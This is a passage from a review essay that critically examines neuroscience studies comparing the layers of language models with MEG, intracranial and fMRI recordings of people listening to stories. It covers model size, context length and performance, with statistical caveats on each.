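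Wav2vec 2.0 is the only one of the 22 models that receives sound, and Raugel and colleagues name their focus on text models as a limitation. A text model receives each word already identified, but a listener has to work it out from the sound. In these recordings, Armeni and colleagues found the first response in the auditory cortex about 50 milliseconds after the start of a word. The layers of a text model have no counterpart to that early stage, so their order can only correspond to what the brain does once it has begun to recognise a word. Testing whether the order extends back to the sound would require causal speech models.

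### Expected and surprising words

Many neuroscientists think that the brain, like a language model, predicts the next word. Raugel and colleagues reasoned that if this shared prediction produced the order, the order should be weak for words that are hard to predict. They used Llama 3 8B to calculate how probable each word was given the text before it, divided the words into four equal groups by probability, and repeated the analysis within each group. Each group contains a little over 20,000 words per listener.

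The temporal score was significant for both the most expected quarter (0.92) and the most surprising one (0.83). The researchers subtracted one quarter's peak time from the other's at each of nine layers and tested whether the difference changed with depth. It did not change significantly (p = 0.61), and using 19 layers gave the same result.

This rules out the idea that the order exists only when the word is easy to guess. It is weaker evidence that predictability makes no difference, although Raugel and colleagues describe the temporal score as independent of predictability. With nine layers, even scores of 0.92 and 0.50 would not differ significantly by the standard test. If surprise delayed every layer equally, the difference between the quarters would be constant across depth, and their test would miss it. Their test could in principle detect a delay confined to the early layers, like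 the one the podcast preprint reported in the inferior frontal gyrus, but whole-head MEG signals might hide an effect in one region.

Using predictability to study prediction in the brain is also a problem because expected words tend to share more information with the words before them. In the same MEG recordings, Schönmann and colleagues found that static embeddings predicted brain activity before a word began more accurately if the word was predictable, by 17% to 46% depending on the listener. They found the same kind of advantage when they predicted the sound of the audiobook, which cannot anticipate anything. Expected and surprising words therefore also differ in how they relate to the preceding text, and similar temporal scores cannot show whether the listeners' brains were predicting.

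The quartile test also does not rule out the alternative explanation that Goldstein and colleagues tested with artificial layers, in which the order reflects only a shift from one word to another. Raugel and colleagues describe a one-word input as having no context, which suggests that the model receives the current word itself. The shift would then be from the current word to the next, which begins roughly 400 milliseconds later in these stories. Raugel and colleagues report no control with artificial layers for the MEG data. They sorted words into quarters by how predictable each word was, but this explanation concerns the word that follows. Sorting the words by how well the model predicted the following word would test this explanation more directly.

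## The effects of model size and context length in the MEG study

All nine models in the main comparison have at least a billion parameters, and each received 50 words of context. To test whether the layer order depends on model size and context length, Raugel and colleagues varied them separately. They compared eight sizes of one model family with 50 words of context, then gave a single model between 1 and 1,000 words. In both experiments, the order was too weak to detect at the low end of the range and strong at the high end.

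### Eight sizes of one model

Models from different companies differ in design and training text as well as size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia family of transformers to avoid this problem. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe training every model on about 300 billion tokens of English text in exactly the same order. Their models had between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI later added smaller ones.

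Raugel and colleagues found that the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, had a temporal score of 0.44, which was not significant. The largest, with 12 billion, scored 0.96 (p < 10⁻⁴). Across all eight models, the temporal score had a correlation of 0.87 with the logarithm of model size (p = 0.01). The alignment score also rose with size.

Every model received the same amount of text, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about the effect of more training data. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) did vary the amount. Using the same amount for every model also gave the small models far more text for their size, about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest compared with 25 for the largest.

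Eight models are enough to show an upward trend but not to measure it precisely. According to Palomar College's *Critical values for Pearson’s Correlation table (r table)*, a correlation over eight points must reach 0.707 to be significant at p < 0.05. The observed 0.87 is well above that, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.98. The individual scores are also uncertain. With nine independent layers, the interval around the smallest model's 0.44 would run from -0.32 to 0.85, so this model could have no layer order or one as strong as GPT-2 XL's.

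The study also seems to use only one training run for each model size, and another run with different random starting weights might give a different score. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released nine more runs for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. They found that the linguistic information in the embeddings was similar from run to run, which is reassuring, but they did not compare the models with brains. Calculating the temporal score for all ten runs of each size would show how much the score varies by chance among the small models, where the uncertainty is greatest.

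Part of the apparent effect of size could also come from small models getting worse late in training, if Raugel and colleagues used the fully trained versions. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters become worse at predicting text late in training. In those with 160 million or fewer, the last layer's embeddings also come to point in very similar directions. The effect on the layer order may be small, because Raugel and colleagues sampled layers only up to 90% of the depth and the embeddings degenerate mainly in the last layer. They could check by repeating the analysis with earlier checkpoints, which EleutherAI has published for every size.

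### Repeated layers in the smallest models

A more serious problem is that the smallest Pythia models have fewer layers than the analysis requires. Raugel and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from the published designs. EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*, a description of the smallest model, lists the number of layers and the width (how many numbers represent each word in a layer) for all ten sizes now available:

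| Parameters | Layers | Width | Layers per 10% of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 6 | 128 | 0.6 |
| 31 million | 6 | 256 | 0.6 |
| 70 million | 6 | 512 | 0.6 |
| 160 million | 12 | 768 | 1.2 |
| 410 million | 24 | 1,024 | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 2.4 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 3.2 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 3.2 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 3.6 |

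The smallest model has six layers, so it can't provide nine different ones at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its depth. Including the static embedding, as *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) does, would give it only seven stages. At least two of the nine points must therefore repeat others, unless the MEG researchers interpolated between layers, which they do not mention. Rounding to the nearest layer would select only five different layers (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5).

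The repeats alone can't explain the low score, because the temporal score would still be 0.98 if those five layers peaked in perfect order and at even intervals. But the repeats make the score much more sensitive to errors. Suppose noise makes the deepest sampled layer appear to peak as early as the shallowest one. In a model with nine different layers and otherwise even spacing, this error would lower the score from 1 to 0.50. In the six-layer model, it would affect two of the nine points and lower the score from 0.98 to 0.22.

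The repeats also make the difference between the smallest and largest models less certain. The standard test for comparing two correlations, here 0.44 and 0.96, gives p ≈ 0.01 if each model has nine independent layers, but p ≈ 0.07 if the smallest has only five.

This problem affects the 14-million-parameter model and at most two others, since every model from 160 million parameters upwards has at least 12 layers. But the 14-million-parameter model is the smallest and has a low score, so it could strongly influence the correlation of 0.87. The number of layers also tends to grow with size across the rest of the family, so even without repeats, the experiment can't separate the effect of more layers from that of wider ones.

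Raugel and colleagues could test this without new recordings by taking five different layers from every model, as *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* does, and recalculating the temporal scores. The three smallest models would be a more direct test because they all have six layers, so repeated layers would affect them equally. Van der Wal and colleagues have published ten training runs of each, so the temporal scores could be averaged across runs. If the average rose from 14 to 70 million parameters, neither the number of layers nor the way of sampling them could be responsible.

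### Little gain beyond a few billion parameters

Raugel and colleagues report that both scores tend to level off among the largest Pythia models. They also tested two much larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, and found no major improvement over smaller ones such as Llama 3.2 3B. These results suggest that the scores level off somewhere between a few billion and 70 billion parameters. They describe this as a saturation "beyond 70B parameters", but they tested no model larger than that.

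A temporal score can't exceed 1, so it has to level off eventually. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 0.96, which left almost no room for improvement, and a larger model could resemble the brain more closely in ways this score would not detect. The alignment score's plateau is more informative because that score is far below its mathematical maximum, although noise in the MEG recordings also limits how high it can go.

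The comparison between Llama models does not isolate the effect of size either. Meta made the 3-billion-parameter model by removing parts of an 8-billion one and then training it partly to reproduce the predictions of 8-billion and 70-billion models (*Llama 3.2*, 2024). The small model may match the brain as well as the large one because it acquired much of what larger models had learned. The 70-billion model that Raugel and colleagues tested had also received extra training to follow instructions.

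An fMRI study found a similar plateau in alignment scores. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, compared models from three families with recordings of nine people listening to stories. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models had the same average score, which was 0.07 higher than that of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a scale where 1 is the estimated noise ceiling. This supports a plateau at about 3 billion parameters, but the fMRI recordings provide no evidence about the order of processing over time.

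### From one word of context to a thousand

To test the effect of context length, Raugel and colleagues gave one model, Llama 3.2 3B, six amounts of preceding text. With a single word and no context, the temporal score was 0.19, which was not significant. With 1,000 words it was 0.93 (p = 0.0003). The score rose quickly up to about 50 words and much more slowly after that. At the pace of these audiobooks, 50 words take about 20 seconds and 1,000 words about seven minutes.

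The context-length experiment is better designed than the comparison of model sizes. The model's weights, the layers, the words and the brain recordings stayed the same, and only the text the model received changed. Differences in training or layer sampling therefore can't explain the result.

The statistical evidence that the temporal score rises steadily with context length is weak, because there are only six context lengths. The correlation was 0.81, and Palomar College's table gives 0.811 as the threshold for p < 0.05 with six points. Raugel and colleagues report p < 0.05, which is possible only if the unrounded correlation was just above that threshold. The correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.98.

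A Pearson correlation understates how consistently the temporal score grows with context length, because it measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and these scores rise steeply and then flatten. If the score rose with every increase in length, a rank correlation would be 1, with a p-value of about 0.003. Comparing the scores for the shortest and longest contexts, 0.19 and 0.93, gives p ≈ 0.01 if the nine layers are independent, but p ≈ 0.14 if they contain only as much information as five independent layers. Raugel and colleagues could get a firmer answer by calculating the temporal scores separately for each of the ten stories and checking how often the longer context gives the higher score.

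When a model receives only one word, without context, each layer assigns the same numbers to every occurrence of that word. The numbers for "bank" differ between layer 5 and layer 20, but neither set changes with the story. The layers still transform the word step by step, but the match between these steps and the timing of the brain's response is weak and unreliable. The shared order seems to arise when the layers combine a word with the text before it.

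It could also arise because information about context changes slowly. A passage's topic stays the same over many words, so brain activity can carry information about it long after any one word. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) describes a related effect in EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. A decoder given only half a second of EEG at a time can still track the passage if the embedding it has to predict contains context.

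If deeper layers contain more of this slowly changing information, their match with the brain may fade more slowly, which would give them a later peak time under Raugel and colleagues' definition. Adding context could then strengthen the order even if the brain did not begin any additional processing steps. Measuring when each layer's alignment score starts to rise, as well as when it peaks, would help distinguish these explanations.

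Raugel and colleagues varied context length in only one Llama model and model size at only one context length, so they could not test whether the two effects are connected. The smallest Pythia model might lack a clear order because it makes little use of the 50 words it receives. In that case, longer context should strengthen the order much more in large models than in small ones. Testing each Pythia model at several context lengths would check this.

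### Context without a record of every word

Gu and Dao (2023) point out in *Mamba* that a transformer does not compress its context. After 1,000 words, it still has a separate representation of each word in every layer, and this kind of memory seems implausible in a brain.

In Mamba, each layer has only its fixed-size state, h. In simplified form, the layer updates h and produces an output y for every new input x:

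hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

yₜ = Chₜ

A determines how much of the old state remains, B how much the new input adds to it, and C what the layer reads out. In Mamba these settings depend on the current input, so the model can learn to keep a character's name and ignore a filler word. The state is the same size after 1,000 words as after one. The model cannot look up earlier words and has only what remains of them in the state.

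Raugel and colleagues repeated the context experiment with the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model. Its temporal and alignment scores rose with context much as Llama's did, and the temporal score kept improving slightly but consistently even at very long contexts. Mamba does not keep a growing record of past words, so such a record is not necessary for the order to strengthen with context. This result makes a similar process in the brain more plausible, though it does not show that the brain stores context as Mamba does.

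Raugel and colleagues describe Mamba's memory as a single hidden state, but each of its layers has its own. Most of the improvement in Llama came within 50 words, or about 20 seconds, so the results are weaker evidence about memory over minutes. Raugel and colleagues also leave open how well such a memory would retain material without meaning, such as a random string of digits, of which people can remember only a few.

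Gu and Dao trained Mamba on the same dataset as Pythia, with the same tokenizer and number of tokens. Comparing the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba and Pythia models at each context length would therefore show the effect of architecture with size and training data held constant, which the comparison with Llama can't do.

### Stronger matches and better predictions

Raugel and colleagues also tested whether models that match the brain more strongly have a clearer layer order. Across all models and context lengths, the temporal score had a correlation of 0.54 with the highest alignment score (p = 0.0009). They interpret this as a link between how well a model predicts brain activity and how closely its processing follows the brain's.

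Some correlation would be likely even without such a link, because both scores come from the same curves. A weak match makes the peak times less reliable, as in the untrained models, which tends to lower the temporal score. This could also explain part of the effects of size and context, since the alignment score rose in both experiments. To test this, the researchers could fit the largest Pythia model on fewer and fewer words until its alignment score was as low as the smallest model's. If its layers still peaked in order, a weak match could not explain why the smallest model lacks a clear order.

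Larger models and longer contexts also improve next-word prediction, so the order might depend on prediction accuracy and only indirectly on size or context. Raugel and colleagues measured how often the next word in the stories was among a model's top three predictions. When they varied the context length, this accuracy was significantly related to the temporal score (p = 0.01). They found no significant relation across Pythia models of different sizes. For the context test, they used Llama 3 8B instead of the 3-billion-parameter model from the main experiment.

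If this analysis also used six context lengths, p = 0.01 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. The temporal score would correlate more strongly with accuracy than it did with context length in the main experiment. That would fit the idea that the order depends on how much useful information the model gets from the text rather than the number of words. But context length changed both accuracy and the temporal score, so their correlation can't show that one causes the other.

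The Pythia result does not rule out a role for performance either, because with eight models even a correlation of 0.70 would not be significant. Raugel and colleagues say they can't yet separate the effects of size and context from those of linguistic performance. Researchers could study the effect of performance by comparing models of similar size that perform differently.

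## Twelve models of similar size: performance and the order of cortical areas

Before the MEG study, Mischler, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether better-performing models of similar size resemble the brain more closely. In *Contextual Feature Extraction Hierarchies Converge in Large Language Models and the Brain*, they compared 12 open models, each with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They measured hierarchy alignment, so their study concerns the order of cortical areas, not the order in time. They posted a preprint in January 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study that November.

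Eight epilepsy patients listened to 20 to 30 minutes of stories and conversations performed by voice actors. The researchers used the 707 intracranial electrodes that responded to speech. For each word, they averaged the strength of each electrode's signal between 70 and 150 hertz over a 100-millisecond window around the middle of the word. They reduced each layer's embeddings to 500 numbers, ten times as many as in the podcast and MEG studies, and used ridge regression to predict the responses from them. Other window widths and embedding lengths gave similar results.

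A single response per word gives no curve of alignment scores over lags, so there is no temporal score. In *Open review of Mischler, Li and colleagues*, the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase (2024) asks whether such a narrow window misses later activity, since some electrodes in earlier work matched a model best 300 to 400 milliseconds after a word began. An electrode that responds that late may still be responding to the previous word in the middle of the current one.

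### How hierarchy alignment is calculated

Mischler and colleagues calculated each model's hierarchy alignment in four steps:

1. They measured the straight-line distance from each electrode to a landmark in the primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, and sorted the electrodes into bins 10 millimetres wide.
2. They rescaled each electrode's 32 alignment scores, one per layer, to run from 0 to 1, and averaged the rescaled scores over the electrodes in each bin.
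3. They found the centre of mass of these averages, which is the average layer number when each layer counts in proportion to its score.
4. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the bins' centres of mass and their distances from the landmark.

If s(l) is a bin's average rescaled score for layer l, its centre of mass is

C = Σ l × s(l) / Σ s(l)

In a hypothetical model with five layers, a bin near the auditory cortex with scores of 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 has its centre of mass at layer 3. A more distant bin with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1 and 0.7 has its centre of mass at about 3.9. If the centre of mass keeps rising as the bins get farther from the auditory cortex, hierarchy alignment is close to 1.

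Like the temporal score, this measure depends on how evenly the centre of mass shifts, not how far, so a progression can score higher by being straighter without being stronger.

Distance is also a crude measure of an area's place in the pathway. Nastase notes that the back of the temporal lobe and the inferior frontal gyrus are far apart but linked by a thick bundle of fibres. Mischler and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using response latency instead of distance. They estimated how long each electrode's activity lagged behind changes in the loudness of the speech and sorted the electrodes into 40-millisecond bins. This latency measures how quickly an area responds to sound, so it does not show when each layer best matches the brain.

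### Better models match the brain better and earlier in the stack

To rank the models, the researchers averaged their results on standard tests of reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning. The scores ran from 0.511 for Galactica, a model for scientific text, to 0.686 for Mistral. Performance correlated strongly with every measure of similarity to the brain:

| Measure | Correlation with performance | p-value |
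|---|---|---|
| Highest alignment score, averaged over electrodes | 0.92 | 0.00002 |
| Hierarchy alignment, by distance | 0.79 | 0.002 |
| Hierarchy alignment, by latency | 0.89 | 0.0001 |
| Best-matching layer | -0.81 | 0.001 |

Nastase asks whether the p-values treat models or electrodes as the sample. The p-values match those from a standard correlation test with 12 points, so the sample is the 12 models. This is more conservative than using hundreds of electrodes, but estimates from so few models are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.79 runs from about 0.39 to 0.94.

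Nastase also objects that neighbouring bins are not independent and that averaging within bins probably inflates each model's hierarchy alignment. He doesn't think this necessarily undermines the comparison between models, and it probably doesn't, because every model was analysed with the same bins. The result also held when Mischler and colleagues split the patients into two groups (0.79 and 0.81), so no single patient produced it.

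A bigger concern is how much the correlation depends on Galactica, which had both the lowest performance and the lowest hierarchy alignment. Its performance was so far below the other models' that it alone accounts for about 45% of the total squared variation in performance. Recalculating the correlation without Galactica would show whether the trend also holds among the other 11 models.

Weak matches could also contribute to the trend, as they could in the MEG study. Rescaling every electrode's scores to run from 0 to 1 makes the noise in a nearly flat curve span the same range as the signal in a steep one. Worse models had lower alignment scores, so this noise would tend to lower their hierarchy alignment most.

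The negative correlation in the last row means that models that perform better tend to match the brain best at an earlier layer. All the models have 32 layers, so differences in depth can't explain this. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports a similar shift to relatively earlier layers as models grow.

Mischler and colleagues suggest that worse models need more layers to extract the same information. They checked this without brain data by comparing the models with one another using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of embeddings represent the same words as similar. The five best models resembled each other at the same depth. The five worst reached a comparable stage only at deeper layers, and their early layers had less in common.

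The order across areas seems to conflict with the podcast study, in which intermediate layers matched best in all four regions. But Mischler and colleagues had many electrodes in and around the auditory cortex, where activity mostly follows the sound of speech, so part of the progression may come from the contrast between hearing areas and language areas rather than from a sequence of steps among the language areas. Calculating hierarchy alignment without the bins nearest the auditory cortex would test this. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), an fMRI study in three languages, found no steady progression of layers across areas.

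Better performance does not necessarily bring a more brain-like order. Mischler and colleagues adapted their measure from vision research, where Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) found the opposite trend in *Brain hierarchy score*. They compared 29 image-recognition networks with fMRI recordings of three people looking at photographs, and the more accurate networks followed the order of the visual areas less closely (r = -0.73). AlexNet, an early and simple network, scored 0.42, while the much more accurate ResNet-152 scored 0.14.

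Nonaka and colleagues suspect that shortcuts between layers are one cause, because they carry early visual information deep into the network. Transformers have these shortcuts too, so this explanation can't apply to language models in the same form. Mischler and colleagues point instead to the common design of their models, which don't have the large differences in architecture found among the image networks.

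### What equal size leaves open

Parameter count alone doesn't determine how well a model matches the brain, because models with the same number of layers and nearly the same number of parameters still differed. The better-performing models tended to match the brain more closely. The study can't identify why some models performed better, but Nastase suggests differences in architecture, training procedure and training data as possible reasons.

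The amount of training text varies more than tenfold. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) gives the figures for Cerebras-GPT, Pythia and OPT. *Galactica* (2022) describes training for about four passes over a corpus of 106 billion tokens. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) gives the figure for Falcon and notes that Mistral's training data are undisclosed. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes Falcon's data as mostly web text.

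| Model | Training tokens | Kind of text | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | 450 billion | 83% scientific papers | 0.511 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 133 billion | The Pile, a mix of 22 sources | 0.570 |
| Pythia | 300 billion | The Pile | 0.582 |
| OPT | 300 billion | A broader mix | 0.598 |
| Falcon | 1,500 billion | Mostly web text | 0.644 |
| Mistral | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 0.686 |

Apart from Galactica, the models trained on more text did at least as well as those trained on less. Galactica processed more text than Cerebras-GPT, Pythia or OPT but still came last, so the kind of text probably matters too. Galactica learned mainly from scientific papers, while the participants listened to stories, so its low hierarchy alignment may reflect unfamiliar material rather than a generally worse model.

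Comparing Cerebras-GPT with Pythia comes closest to separating the effect of the amount of training text from the effect of its kind. Both models learned from the Pile, but Pythia processed more than twice as much of it. Pythia did slightly better on the tests Mischler and colleagues used, and also on the seven tasks Dey and colleagues ran (0.540 against 0.512). But the models also differ in other training settings, and a single pair can't establish how more data affects similarity to the brain.

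Some of the 12 models are also closely related. XwinLM and LeoLM are both versions of Llama 2 that received further training, in LeoLM's case on German text. Counting these three as one model would leave ten independent points, and a correlation of 0.79 would then have a p-value of about 0.007 instead of 0.002. The link between performance and hierarchy alignment would still be statistically significant. The similarity among the five best models is harder to interpret, because they include Llama 2, XwinLM and the first LLaMA. Part of their apparent convergence on one way of processing language may be due to their shared origins.

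XwinLM had the highest hierarchy alignment of the 12 models, although Mistral performed better. XwinLM is a version of Llama 2 with further training, so comparing the two would show whether further training can change hierarchy alignment while the size and the original training data stay the same.

### Context and the advantage of better models

Mischler and colleagues also limited the models to the most recent 1 to 100 tokens of text and recalculated the correlation between performance and hierarchy alignment at each length. The correlation was positive at every length except one token, but significant only at 50 tokens or more. Mistral's tokenizer produced about 1.15 tokens per word in the recordings' transcripts, so 50 tokens correspond to roughly 43 words.

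The context experiment with MEG tracked the layer order of a single model, whereas this result concerns the gap between better and worse models. A nonsignificant correlation at 10 tokens doesn't mean that the models lack an order at that length, because they might all follow the brain's order equally well or equally badly. With 12 models, a correlation becomes significant at about 0.58, so a small increase could make it significant. The result suggests that better models need a few dozen words to show their advantage in hierarchy alignment, but it does not establish 50 tokens as a turning point.

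Better models also seem to make more use of context. The researchers measured how much a model's embeddings changed when it received the full context instead of one token. This change had a rank correlation of 0.66 with performance and 0.84 with the highest alignment score. But the full context was only one passage of about 30 to 60 seconds, so the study provides no evidence about context over several minutes.

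Context improved the match more in the inferior frontal gyrus than in the auditory cortex or the superior temporal gyrus, which fits the longer timescales of areas further along the pathway. The average improvement was even larger in the subcentral gyrus, an area involved in articulation, but it varied too much between electrodes to be significant.

Nastase adds that half an hour of speech contains few rare sentence structures, and these might separate good models from bad ones most clearly. A longer recording could therefore change the models' ranking as well as make it more precise.

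### A later fMRI study of 14 models

Lei, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Think like the Brain?*, made a similar comparison using fMRI recordings of Mandarin speakers listening to a 99-minute Chinese audiobook of *The Little Prince*. They estimated one brain response for each of the audiobook's 1,577 sentences. Thirteen of the 14 models have between 6.7 and 9 billion parameters, and the other, BERT, is much smaller.

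Middle layers usually predicted brain activity best, and models that performed better tended to have higher alignment scores. In the 2025 preprint, Lei and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 (p = 0.03), and the p-value is what a standard test over the 13 larger models would give. This correlation is positive, like the 0.92 from the intracranial recordings, but it is much weaker evidence.

One problem is the measure of performance. For every Chinese sentence, Lei and colleagues compared the model's embedding with those of five English sentences, and the model scored a point if the intended translation was the closest. Some of the wrong options mean almost the same as the right one. In their example, one replaces "wild animal" with "wild beast", and another puts the sentence into the passive. A model that represents meaning well could place these as close to the Chinese sentence as the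 intended translation. The best model scored 31.4% and the worst 6.4%, while random guessing would give 20%. The test may therefore measure sensitivity to wording more than comprehension.

The models are also not all independent, because ten of the 13 form five pairs, each consisting of a base model and a version with extra training to follow instructions. Counting each pair once leaves eight models, for which a correlation of 0.60 would have a p-value of about 0.12. The pairs also allow a more controlled comparison. The instruction-trained version did better on the translation test in all five pairs, but the increase in alignment scores was not quite significant.

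Lei and colleagues conclude that better performance drives models towards "brain-like hierarchies", but their correlation can't show that performance is the cause. They also did not measure hierarchy alignment, so their study gives some support only for a link between performance and alignment scores.

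## Larger models in intracranial recordings: better prediction, weaker layer order

Mischler and colleagues compared models of one size. In *Scale matters*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared models ranging from 82 million to 70 billion parameters, using the podcast recordings that Goldstein and colleagues analysed. Larger models predicted brain activity better, but their best-matching layers were closer to the input, and the order of cortical areas was harder to see. The journal *eLife* published the final version in September 2026 as *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*.

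Hong and colleagues count ten patients, one more than Goldstein and colleagues, but they too analyse 160 electrodes, from eight of the patients. They test additional models on the same podcast, so any peculiarity of the podcast would affect both studies.

The models come from four transformer families: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Llama 2. Each model received as much preceding text as its maximum context allowed, from 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 to 4,096 for Llama 2, so the families differ in context length as well as in design and training text. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers focused on four GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 20 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile and have the same maximum context. The largest uses a different tokenizer, so the comparison is slightly less strict than the one between Pythia models.

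### Better prediction in most regions

The researchers fitted a ridge regression for every layer, electrode and lag, and tested it on unbroken stretches of the podcast. Their alignment score was each electrode's highest correlation across all layers and lags, averaged over the 160 electrodes. The score rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in model size and levelled off at around 7 billion parameters.

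The largest GPT-Neo model predicted activity significantly better than the smallest in every region except the temporal pole, which has only six electrodes. About a third of the 160 electrodes showed a significant improvement individually. In BA45, one half of Broca's area, prediction improved little beyond 1.3 billion parameters.

The largest model had an advantage at most lags from two seconds before a word's onset to 575 milliseconds after it. Two seconds is five or six words at the podcast's pace, so part of the advantage probably comes from a better representation of words the patients had already heard.

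Taking the highest correlation also favours large models, because the highest of a set of noisy scores tends to rise with the number of scores. For each electrode, a six-layer model has 966 combinations of layer and lag, while an 80-layer model has 12,880. The bias is probably small because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Choosing the layer and lag on the training words and then scoring the held-out words would remove it.

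Larger models also have longer embeddings, which give the regression more predictors. Hong and colleagues therefore shortened all embeddings to 50 numbers with principal component analysis and used ordinary regression. Scores were lower overall but still rose with the logarithm of model size, so longer embeddings can't fully explain the trend.

A reviewer whose comments were published with *Scale matters* pointed out that shortening the embeddings seemed to lower the scores of larger models most. The researchers replied that principal component analysis may discard information that varies little across words but still helps predict brain activity. If so, the earlier podcast study and the MEG study also discarded information that gives large models part of their advantage.

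According to the final paper, the researchers computed the components for this check separately on the training and test words. If they did, the 50 numbers would mean different things in the two sets, which would lower every score. The description may only mean that they learned the components from the training words, as Goldstein and colleagues did.

### Why the improvement levels off

An earlier fMRI study, *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023), found both the logarithmic rise and a plateau. It compared six OPT models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, using recordings of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcasts. Prediction accuracy rose by about 4.4% for each tenfold increase in model size, then levelled off beyond about 30 billion parameters. A tenfold increase in brain data had a much larger effect, raising accuracy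 by 122% for the smallest model.

Antonello and colleagues suspect that the plateau occurs because the embeddings are too wide for the amount of brain data. Their regression used four delayed copies of each embedding to allow for the slow blood response. This gives 28,672 inputs per image for the 30-billion-parameter model and 36,864 for the 66-billion one, while the regression had only about 33,000 images to learn from. The larger model therefore has more inputs than images, which makes the regression weights harder to estimate.

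The same explanation fits the plateau in the podcast data. The regression trains on about 4,500 words, nine-tenths of the roughly 5,000 available. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model represents each word with 4,096 numbers per layer, and OPT's 13-billion one with 5,120, so the inputs begin to outnumber the training examples at about the model size where the scores stop rising. This is not a sharp limit, because ridge regression can work with more inputs than examples. The analysis with 50 numbers per embedding tests the explanation directly, since width can't cause a plateau there.

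Hong and colleagues suggest instead that the podcast may be too short to show a benefit from the largest models. These models kept getting better at predicting its text, but half an hour of speech may contain too few rare sentence structures for this to improve the match with the brain. Alignment scores did rise when the regression was trained on more of the podcast. Repeating that analysis at every model size would show whether the plateau moves to larger models with more data.

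It is also unclear whether performance declines after the plateau. Among models with more than 13 billion parameters, only the 66-billion-parameter OPT model performed significantly worse than some smaller models.

Oota and colleagues found the plateau at a smaller size. In all three model families, models with 3 billion parameters matched those with 7 to 14 billion. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern when the nine participants read the stories instead of hearing them. Size mattered most in areas that combine information into larger meanings, such as the angular gyrus.

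| Study | Recording | Data for fitting | Approximate plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oota and colleagues | fMRI | 3,737 images | 3 billion parameters |
| Hong and colleagues | ECoG | About 4,500 words | 7 billion parameters |
| Antonello and colleagues | fMRI | About 33,000 images | 30 billion parameters |

The plateau came at the largest model size in the study with the most data per person. This suggests that it partly reflects the amount of data recorded, rather than models fully matching the brain at that size. But the studies also differ in their models and methods, and embedding width can't explain all of the results. Oota and colleagues also used four delayed copies of each embedding, so even an embedding of 1,000 numbers would give their regression more inputs than images. This was probably true of all their models, yet accuracy still improved between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

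Model width can't explain the MEG plateau either. Raugel and colleagues predicted each model's activations from the MEG recordings, so the number of inputs, the MEG sensors, was the same for every model. The plateau more likely comes from noise in the recordings or a real limit to how closely the models resemble the brain.

### The best-matching layer moves towards the input

In the smallest GPT-Neo model, alignment scores peaked about three-quarters of the way through the layers. In the largest, they peaked much earlier and then gradually declined, and most electrodes matched best with layers in the first quarter. In all four model families, the best layer came relatively earlier as model size increased, though the rate of this shift differed between families.

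The relative depth of the best layer depends on more than model size. Antonello and colleagues found that the best layer in OPT's 30-billion-parameter model was layer 33 of 48, at 69% relative depth. For LLaMA's 33-billion-parameter model, they used layer 18 of 60, at 30%. These models are nearly the same size, but LLaMA's training set was almost eight times as large, and the two families also differ in design. The GPT-Neo models share a family and a text collection, so size or depth probably contributes to the shift among them.

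The order of cortical areas also became less clear in larger models. In the smallest model, electrodes in the superior temporal gyrus, close to the auditory cortex, matched earlier layers than electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus. The 1.3-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern and the 2.7-billion one showed part of it, but the 20-billion one did not.

*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that the order reappears in the largest model among electrodes whose best-matching layer is in the first half of the model. For these electrodes, the best layer averaged 22% relative depth in the middle superior temporal gyrus and 37% in BA44, part of Broca's area. The other three regions averaged between 29.7% and 31.1%, with standard deviations of 16 to 18 percentage points, so their order is uncertain. The researchers also selected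 these electrodes by their best layer, the quantity they were testing, so this is weak evidence that the order holds in the largest model.

Mischler and colleagues found a clearer order of areas in better models, which seems to contradict this result. But hierarchy alignment doesn't measure how far the best layer shifts from one area to the next. If a large model follows the same order in a smaller share of its layers, the areas' best layers will be closer in relative depth while hierarchy alignment stays high. Calculating hierarchy alignment for the four GPT-Neo models would show whether the order weakens or is only compressed.

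### Composing meaning, then predicting the next word
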